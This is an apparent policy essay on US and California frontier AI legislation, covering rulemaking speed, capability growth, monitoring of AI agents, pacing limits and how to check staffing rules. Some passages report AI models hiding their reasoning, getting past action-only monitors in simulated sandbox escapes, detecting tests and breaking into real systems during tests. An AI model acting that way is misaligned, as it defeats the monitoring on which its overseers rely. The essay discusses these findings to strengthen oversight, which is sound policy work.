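In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

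SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk with almost the same figures as this threshold, so it is less unusual than it sounds. But a standard limited to harms of that size could miss early warnings. The first sign of trouble at OpenAI was an improvised message board, and nobody reading that alert would have expected 50 deaths. A duty to respond therefore has to cover alerts whose importance is still unknown.

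Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development overall. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and would have to meet safety thresholds before developing it further. The government could block models that failed independent tests.

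Those duties would begin earlier than an approval at release would. Staffing and training are not among the five principles, but an evaluator with an employee's access could easily find out whether the company's alerts go unread. If the thresholds measured only how a model behaves, the evaluator could report that the company had no night shift, but the government could not penalise the company for it.

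Senate negotiators were working on another approach in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care covers staffing even if the law doesn't mention it, because a court can decide whether a reasonable company would have had somebody on call. But courts would define the duty one lawsuit at a time, and the draft would prevent states from writing more precise rules.

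The table compares the main proposals. It uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Staffing and operation | Beyond current practice | When it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Partly, through "meaningful human oversight" | Probably | Mostly 18 months after enactment |
| MONITOR Act | Government approves, verifiers test | Only through conditions on approval | Yes, by refusing approval | Before each release |
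| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers, subject to government minimums | Arguably, through framework rules or verifiers | Yes, if a model's risks outweigh its benefits | Frameworks within a year, verifiers later |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Only for stopping a system | Yes, for shutdown | Rules due in 90 days |
| California recommendations | State | Yes, if lawmakers write it in | Yes, for kill switches | No bill yet |

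### How soon a standard could bind

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after the delay.

Verifiers under the July FRONTIER bill would take longer still. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first verifier had a licence, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, which would have to report within six months. Even if the first licence came on the same day as the rules, the first report could arrive two years after enactment.

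The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which could include round-the-clock monitoring. But a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger, so it could not serve as a permanent staffing rule.

None of these periods has started. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors must then introduce them again. Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before then.

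Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A bill that President Trump vetoed would therefore need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to become law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

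California could act sooner. Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of its legislature, which returns on 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the recommendations. A combined standard would also be easiest to add in California, because lawmakers have not yet written the bill. Companies might challenge a state law in court.

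### Who should write the standard

In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that any federal law let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They argued that developers had not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping even their own promises.

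Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator would collect evidence from developers, government scientists and independent researchers, then use its own judgement to set the standard rather than average what companies already do. It could require more than any developer had achieved, because proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". The standards would cover "operational conduct" as well as what models can do, which gives staffing rules a firmer basis than SAFE's reference to oversight. Teams of government examiners would inspect each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

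ARI's floor could never drop, but technical requirements could loosen if the public stayed as safe as before. For example, a company with a better monitor could use fewer reviewers.

There are good arguments for leaving more to the companies, as the FRONTIER Act does. Developers have the deepest technical knowledge, as ARI accepts. Private verifiers can update their tests without waiting for a new regulation, and under the July bill a verifier whose methods had become obsolete would lose its licence. The government may not have enough examiners, and ARI itself doubts that the government could continuously examine every developer as the industry grows. Government standards can disappear after an election, as the nursing-home rule and the carbon capture requirements did.

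Amodei also argues that a leading company can raise standards by example. Anthropic tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of its safety practices persuaded them, and Amodei says rivals then take more interest in those practices. This may work for practices that attract staff or customers, but it is less likely to work for an overnight on-call rota, which is expensive and which most customers never see.

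ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet, and Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A developer that chooses its own verifier may also choose a lenient one. The July FRONTIER bill would reduce this danger by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and revoking the licence of any that approved inadequate measures, though revoking a licence after a disaster would do little for the people harmed.

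The case for letting companies write their own standards is strong for the design of safety technology but much weaker for operating practice. A regulator that could not build a monitor can still require someone to answer its alerts. Developers also have less reason to be strict about practice, because every false alarm interrupts their work, while outsiders bear part of the harm when a real alarm is missed. The government should therefore set minimum operating practices, while developers design the monitors and verifiers test them.

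### Regulating companies or models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued that frontier AI law should regulate companies rather than individual models. That approach suits a staffing rule because a company's on-call team may cover a dozen models, including several the public doesn't know about. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would leave most of that team's work unregulated.

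The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint already go partway. Both decide which developers to cover partly by company size, measured by AI spending and, in the FRONTIER Act, revenue. But both also require the company to have trained, or started to train, a model using about 10^26 operations. The July FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. This is a mistake, because the threshold should fall if better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power. ARI's blueprint would let the regulator adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

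Of the proposals, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would regulate companies most directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company would need a federal charter to operate. Each company would need a technical safety specialist on its board and an independent chief safety officer, and its executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. These are the most specific personnel requirements in any of the proposals, but they apply to directors and executives. The Act would not have required more training for OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the test in June.

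A rule based on company size alone would require too much of some companies and too little of others, because the number of people a company needs depends on what its models do. The first section's duty to read every alert avoids this problem because the work grows with the number of alerts. Company-based rules can also miss work done by contractors such as Irregular, which built the test environments in which Claude models broke into real systems. The July FRONTIER bill would apply a verifier's duties to its subcontractors, and lawmakers could similarly extend a developer's duties to companies that run its tests.

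### A clause that would authorise the standard

A legislature could remove most of the doubts about these proposals with four sentences:

> The Secretary shall by rule require each covered developer to use the safety technology that the Secretary specifies, together with the number, training and authority of staff and the operating procedures needed to make it work. The Secretary shall base the rule on the most protective practices that any covered developer has shown to be workable, and may require more if developers have a reasonable prospect of complying by the date the rule sets. The rule shall apply to testing, internal use and released products, and to contractors that work for a developer. A developer may use a different method, including a fully automatic one, if it first proves to the Secretary that the method is at least as safe.

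The word "shall" requires the Secretary to act, as Congress required the NRC to act on training. "Any covered developer" keeps the industry average from becoming the limit, and "base the rule on" lets the Secretary disregard a fast response time that a company achieved by counting only its easiest alerts. The reasonable-prospect test is close to the one the D.C. Circuit applied to the lead standard, so judges would have a precedent.

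The clause still needs two definitions. "Covered developer" should depend mainly on AI spending, so that a company can't avoid coverage by keeping its most capable model in-house. The definition of "safety technology" should list the measures Congress has in mind, including monitors, test environments, misuse filters and the protection of model weights, and let the Secretary add others. The list would make it harder for a company to argue, as opponents of EPA's power-plant rule did, that an agency had found a large new power in a vague word.

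## What happens when AI capability moves faster than rulemaking?

The clause at the end of the previous section would require a regulator to write a rule but sets no deadline. Regulators of other hazards have often taken years to write rules, while AI developers finish new models every few months. By the time a rule on monitoring agents took effect, developers might be running agents quite different from the ones its drafters had studied.

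### How long rules take

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a workplace safety standard between 1981 and 2010. The time ranged from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and experts blamed growing procedural requirements, a demanding standard of review in the courts, and shifting priorities. When OSHA concentrated on one standard, it gave several others less attention.

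OSHA is slower than most agencies. It takes about 50% longer than EPA to issue a rule, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, which implies that EPA takes roughly five years. Deadlines seem to help. Congress set them for nine of the 58 standards the auditors examined, and Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that OSHA finished those in half the time on average. The deadlines may not fully explain the difference, because Congress probably chose subjects it already considered urgent.

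Revising a rule takes years too. EPA has to review its limits on toxic air pollutants every eight years. The EU aims to update each industry's reference document on the same cycle, and national authorities then have four years to update permits accordingly. If engineers find a better technique just after a European document comes out, 12 years could pass before any plant has to match it.

Most of the SAFE Act would become binding after 18 months, which is quick by comparison and close to the fastest that OSHA managed for any standard in three decades. The deadlines for first rules are even shorter in the July FRONTIER bill (180 days) and the AI Kill Switch Act (90 days).

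### How fast capability grows

METR (2026) measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which METR records or estimates for a set of software and research tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729.

The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days when measured only from 2023, and 89 days when measured only from 2024. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow on each trend while a rule was pending.

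| Delay before the rule binds | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 7 times | 17 times |
| 18 months | 7 times | 18 times | 71 times |

If the middle trend is rounded to one doubling every four months, eighteen months contain 4.5 doublings, which is about a 23-fold increase. If a developer's best model could do a day's work when Congress passed the SAFE Act, its successor could do about 23 days' work, roughly a working month, by the time most of the Act took effect.

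That does not make the successor 23 times as dangerous, or 23 times better at anything except this measure. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the time horizon of the best models grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Over roughly the same period, the best score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from about 75% to 85%. Both measures describe much the same progress, but the first tripled while the second rose by ten points. The danger depends on whether a model can do particular things, such as break out of a sandbox, and it might gain that ability with a small improvement or still lack it after a large one.

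The figure is also uncertain. METR's range for the 131-day trend is 107 to 161 days, which gives an 11-fold to 35-fold increase over 18 months. An older set of test tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone raised the 18-month figure from 10-fold to 18-fold. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Extending the trend too far also gives absurd results. Over OSHA's average of seven years, a four-month doubling time gives a two-million-fold increase, so a model that can now do a task that takes a person one day would be able to do one that takes about 8,000 working years.

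A regulator who tests today's models while drafting a rule should expect the rule to govern considerably more capable models.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The pace may since have increased. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to extracts in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

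Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR also warned that the speed-up might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

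In staff surveys, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The models were improving only about twice as fast, so regulators should not base rules on researchers' own estimates of their productivity.

The evidence does not support combining METR's two results by halving the doubling time from four months to two, which would give a 512-fold increase in 18 months. The November figure describes one company's scores on an index of many benchmarks, while the time horizon measures the length of tasks. Past trends have also changed when developers found new methods. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures. The best fit had a separate trend for reasoning models,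 which work through a problem at length before they answer and have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Some writers doubt that urgent rules are needed. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the largest economic and social effects will take decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. That is a good reason to allow more time for rules on AI in hospitals and banks, but a weak reason to delay rules on developers' own tests and internal use, where the 2026 incidents happened, because a developer can put a new model to work the day it finishes training.

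### A hazard that grows and a control that weakens

An incinerator's filter has to capture much the same mercury every year. A well-maintained filter works about as well in year eight as in year one, and by then engineers have probably designed a better one. People suffer while they wait for a pollution rule, but the rule still fits the problem when it arrives.

For AI agents, the hazard grows over time and the controls can weaken. The company in the first section has a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous actions and five reviewers who read all 1,000 daily alerts. If its agents attempt ten dangerous actions a day, about one gets through every two days. Suppose that a year later the company has the same software and staff but runs three times as many agents, and the newer ones are harder to monitor, so the software catches only 80% of dangerous actions. The reviewers can read only a third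 of the 3,000 daily alerts. The company now stops 0.80 × 1/3 ≈ 27% of the 30 dangerous actions attempted each day, and 22 get through.

A rule requiring five reviewers would have allowed all of this. A rule requiring someone to read every alert would have made the company hire ten more, raising the share stopped to 80%. The other 20% would still have gotten through until someone improved the monitor.

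The numbers are invented, but there is evidence that monitors can weaken in this way. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones at getting past a monitor that saw only their actions. These models were following instructions, so the result is evidence of ability, but only weak evidence of how often a model would try this unprompted. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

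METR (2026) described an experiment in which one model worked on a second task it was not supposed to be doing, and another model reviewed its actions. The reviewer's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the model it was watching. A company that upgrades its agents and keeps the old monitor may therefore lose protection without noticing. Upgrading the monitor can restore some of that protection.

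Tests can also become less useful over time. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A rule that required developers to test models and read their reasoning could therefore protect people less each year, even if every company obeyed it. AI regulators may have to revise such a rule just to maintain its original level of protection, whereas pollution regulators review their rules mainly to make them stricter.

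### AI that helps with safety

AI also speeds up work on the controls. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattering the user, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If agents can do the same for large models and for monitors, controls might improve about as fast as capabilities.

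The researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. There is no such score for deciding which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

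METR's estimate of faster progress also applies mainly to well-specified tasks, so AI may speed up most work that a computer can grade, whether on safety or on capabilities. A regulator can reasonably expect monitors to get better quickly at catching planted actions, and could raise the required catch rate often. The regulator should be slower to let AI decide whether a developer's overall safety plan is adequate.

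### Keeping a rule up to date

Lawmakers have several ways to shorten the gap between a rule and the technology it covers.

| Device | How the requirement changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard by reference | An outside body revises a document that the law cites | Industry may dominate the body |
| Short review cycle | The regulator revises the rule on set dates | Staff time and repeated lawsuits |
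| Automatic tightening | A schedule or comparison in the rule raises the requirement | Companies may be unable to comply |
| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it | Protection can vanish in a political deadlock |
| Capability trigger | Stricter duties begin when a model passes a set point | Tests can miss the moment |
| Emergency order | An official or judge stops a model | Temporary and easy to misuse |
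| Limit on pace | Developers must wait before the next step | Delayed benefits and possible gains for rivals |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US rule that incorporates a private standard covers only the edition that the government approved, so the rule does not update automatically when the standard does. If a standards body published a better method for testing monitors six months after that approval, developers could keep using the old method until the agency amended its rule. Congress could shorten this delay by letting the regulator adopt a new edition through a brief public notice.

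The July FRONTIER bill would require annual reviews, eight times as frequent as those in pollution law, but even a year between reviews may be too long. Bengio's International AI Safety Report was meant to be annual, yet it needed an update within months of the first edition. But more frequent reviews would compete for the same few experts, as OSHA's standards did. A regulator could save effort by opening a review only after an incident or when a developer finishes a much more capable model.

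A rule that tightens automatically needs no new decision. Suppose a rule allows monitors to miss 5% of planted dangerous actions in the first year and halves the allowance every year. By the fourth year the limit is about 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets it, a tester would need about 480 planted actions with no misses, compared with 59 in the first year. The costs would rise even if engineers had found no better method. A fixed schedule also cannot adjust to how fast the agents are improving.

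A better rule would tie the control to the agent. It could bar a developer from running a new agent outside a sealed environment until the developer's monitor has passed a test against that agent. The developer would then have to improve the monitor whenever it improved the agent, at whatever speed it chose. If it could not build a good enough monitor, the agent would have to stay in the sealed environment. Regulators should therefore acknowledge openly that the rule could limit capability, and defend it on that basis.

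Expiry dates make lawmakers revisit laws, but the effect of letting a law expire depends on what the law does. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a three-year period in which states could not enact certain kinds of AI law. States regain their powers when such a ban expires, but people lose protection when a safety rule expires, and a developer that disliked the rule could end it by blocking a vote on renewal. A safety rule should therefore stay in force until a replacement is ready, and the regulator should have a deadline for proposing one.

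#### Capability triggers

Most frontier AI laws apply once the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. The figure of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, before any model on the market had crossed that line. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A dangerous model could fall below the threshold because developers can find more efficient training methods or derive a small model that inherits much of a larger one's behaviour.

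Such thresholds vary in how easy they are to change. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself. California's law requires only an annual reassessment. Under a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Changes to the threshold would then face the same delays as any other legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers also provide for replacing the metric itself if it stops being useful.

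A trigger based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but someone has to judge when a model has reached it. METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report about AI's role in AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the level of risk because of its sample size and wording. In November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the existing evidence already showed that the threshold had been met.

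That threshold applies to acceleration the company observes or expects, and a legal trigger should work the same way. If the duty to improve monitors begins only after a dangerous ability appears in a test, protection may be poor during the developer's first months with the model. An outside evaluator should make the forecast, because the developer has a commercial reason to predict that the threshold will be reached later.

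#### Emergency orders

Emergency powers let agencies act quickly, though agencies may hesitate to use them. OSHA can issue temporary standards for urgent hazards, as it did for vinyl chloride in 1974, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, according to Construction Dive. The US government acted much faster on AI in June 2026, when an export directive led Anthropic to suspend access to two models until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

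Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A hearing protects a company from an arbitrary order, but requiring the danger to be imminent could delay an order until it was too late to help.

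An emergency order can temporarily protect people while a regulator writes a proper rule. It would take six of the July FRONTIER bill's 90-day orders in a row to cover 18 months.

### Limiting the pace of capability

The SAFE draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. METR's time horizon would be a poor unit for a numerical limit. When METR changed its test tasks, the measured doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so a developer accused of going too fast could reasonably blame the test. Developers could also concentrate on abilities that the test doesn't measure.

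Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 avoid this by limiting one use of the model instead. A developer that trains a frontier model with greatly improved capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make the next generation more capable. A regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which AI builds better AI and gives people time to study each new model.

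Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security work. It also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and says it will wait longer if that work is not finished.

If a rule makes developers wait before using a new model in research on its successors, the length of the wait matters a great deal. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. With a 14-day wait, the July model could have joined that research by mid-August. A 90-day wait would have kept it out until October, by which time Anthropic had finished at least one newer model, so researchers would always have been working with models at least a generation old.

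Waiting to use the newest model for research would not stop progress, since researchers could carry on with older models. Suppose a new generation takes six months to build and the newest model speeds up research by 20%. In the first three months, researchers using older models would do work that would take 2.5 months with the newest one, so the developer would lose about half a month per generation, or one month a year. If the newest model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be three months a year. The limit therefore slows development most when AI is contributing most to it, as it should.

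Regulators still need far longer than 60 to 90 days to write a new rule. The wait would be more useful if it ended only when the developer had shown that its monitors worked against the new model. The automatic rule described above would already require that test before the model left its sealed environment, so one test could meet both requirements.

### Objections to slowing down

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Others think even a modest limit is infeasible because nobody could check compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which they could not detect from a distance. Similarly, a data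 centre training a successor model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions.

This objection is strong against relying on a treaty with China but weaker against a domestic law, because a regulator can send people into companies. METR had no legal power, but it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and internal documents at Anthropic. An examiner with such power could record when a training run ended and check the company's logs for when its researchers first used the model.

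Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. Some work is hard to classify. A better way of training agents to follow instructions, for example, could make them both safer and more useful. A law could let an examiner settle doubtful cases and publish the decisions, but some developers would still get capability research through as safety work.

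On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, so nobody can say which models advance it. A regulator could avoid this problem by applying the wait to every new model trained above a certain size. The wait would then cover some harmless models too, but it would only delay their developers from using them to build more capable ones.

#### Would rivals gain?

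Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. A limit that bound every American developer would leave their order roughly unchanged, but it could reduce their lead over China. On the figures in the earlier example, losing one month a year would erase a lead of six to 12 months in six to 12 years, and losing three months a year would erase it in two to four. Both calculations assume that Chinese developers would not slow down and that they gain nothing from copying American models.

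A country can also lose its lead through theft. A rival that stole the weights of the best American model could catch up in a day, and Anthropic is using part of its delay to make such theft harder. If a wait gives developers time to secure their models, it may preserve more of the lead than it gives up. That argument weakens as the wait gets longer, because most of the security work would eventually be done.

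President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, models the race mathematically, according to The New Indian Express. In the model, a bigger prize for winning leaves fewer circumstances in which it makes sense for both sides to hold back. The leader may also pause while the follower speeds up to overtake it. The follower stops doing so when it comes to think that losing control of AI would do it more harm, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. Sharing evidence with Chinese officials about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could therefore do more than export controls to make a joint slowdown possible.

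Developers are unlikely to slow down much without a law. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But testers later told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of that excuse for relaxing safeguards.

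#### Too strict or too weak?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI, and that large companies would write the rules and shut out smaller ones. The first objection supports requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing appeals to a judge. The second is less persuasive against a waiting period, which would set back the largest developers most because they have the best models to release.

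Other critics think the limits are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. The arithmetic above partly supports him, since a 90-day wait would delay a developer by only a few months a year even if the newest model doubled the speed of research. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Such a pause would close the gap between rules and technology, but it would forgo far more of AI's benefits, and it couldn't end until Congress finished the rules.

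Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to any scheme that judges models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before with official approval. Their objection is a serious problem for a regulator that has to certify a model as safe. A regulator would have an easier job if it ended a waiting period on narrower grounds, by checking whether the developer's monitor catches actions planted by the new model and whether staff stop them in time. Passing that check would not prove the model safe, and the regulator should not describe it as approval.

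## How can compliance with staffing, training and operating rules be checked?

An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a company has installed a monitor, but checking whether anyone responds to its alerts is much harder, because attention varies from hour to hour and leaves little trace.

In the first section's example, five trained reviewers read all 1,000 daily alerts. Suppose that all five work from nine to five, that alerts arrive evenly around the clock, and that flagged actions go ahead unless someone blocks them. The reviewers' training certificates are genuine, and the log has no unread alerts when they go home. But two-thirds of the alerts arrive while nobody is on duty, and the reviewers read those only after the actions have happened. The company stops 95% × 1/3, or about 32%, of dangerous actions, less than the 38% it stopped with two reviewers. To cover the whole day,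 it would need six reviewers, two on each of three shifts.

### How other industries check

Regulators of other hazards combine several methods, because each one misses something.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations and simulator tests | Staff who don't know what to do | Staff who know but aren't paying attention |
| Records and interviews | Missing staff, late responses, procedures nobody follows | False records, rehearsed answers |
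| Resident inspectors | Everyday habits, and gaps between the manual and the work | Whatever happens when the inspector is elsewhere |
| Unannounced drills and planted tests | How people perform on an ordinary day | Situations the testers did not think of |
| Incident reports | Near misses that only insiders saw | Incidents that nobody noticed or wanted to report |
| Protected whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Problems that staff have come to see as normal |

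US nuclear regulation uses all six. To get a licence, reactor operators must pass a written examination and an operating test, partly on a simulator of their control room. To keep it, they take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Examiners can simulate an accident that most operators will never face, but the operators know they are being watched.

In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, even though the operators were licensed and the plant had resident NRC inspectors. In 2007 the NRC received a tip that security guards at the plant were sleeping on duty. It passed the tip to the company, which investigated and found no evidence. A guard then filmed colleagues asleep, and the video reached a television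 station. An AI regulator that receives a tip about an unstaffed night shift should therefore check it directly before asking the company.

Planted tests can give the clearest results. In 2015, according to press reports of a leaked official review, undercover testers got banned items past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Airports also run a routine version of this test, in which software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. An AI company could run a similar test by planting fake alerts and recording whether staff notice them.

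Incident reporting depends on whether people feel safe making reports. American aviation's confidential reporting system is run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator also usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it can rise when more goes wrong or when staff become more honest.

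Whistleblowers need protection from their employers. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves managing serious safety risks, which may leave out a contractor who reads alerts overnight. Some insiders speak up anyway. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts how David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company. Robinson argued that new rules would not be enough unless the companies' culture also changed.

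### Evidence on planning and staffing rules

Rules that leave the details to companies can change how those companies behave. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories to study state laws that required them to plan how to prevent pollution. Factories under these laws cut toxic releases more than other factories did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

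The weakness is that factories report their own releases to the government. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which compares states that adopted prevention programmes at different times, also finds strong evidence that such programmes affect pollution. But according to the paper, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can check the figures. Bennear's result is therefore encouraging about planning rules, but it does not show that regulators can rely on companies' own figures.

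Planning requirements have a worse record when no outsider enforces them. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme. It required managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and set up staff training, but it did not require any particular technology or level of performance. In 2000, the business scholars King and Lenox compared members with non-members and found that members were improving more slowly. The programme had no outside audits or real penalties in the years they studied, so a company could join for its reputation and change little.

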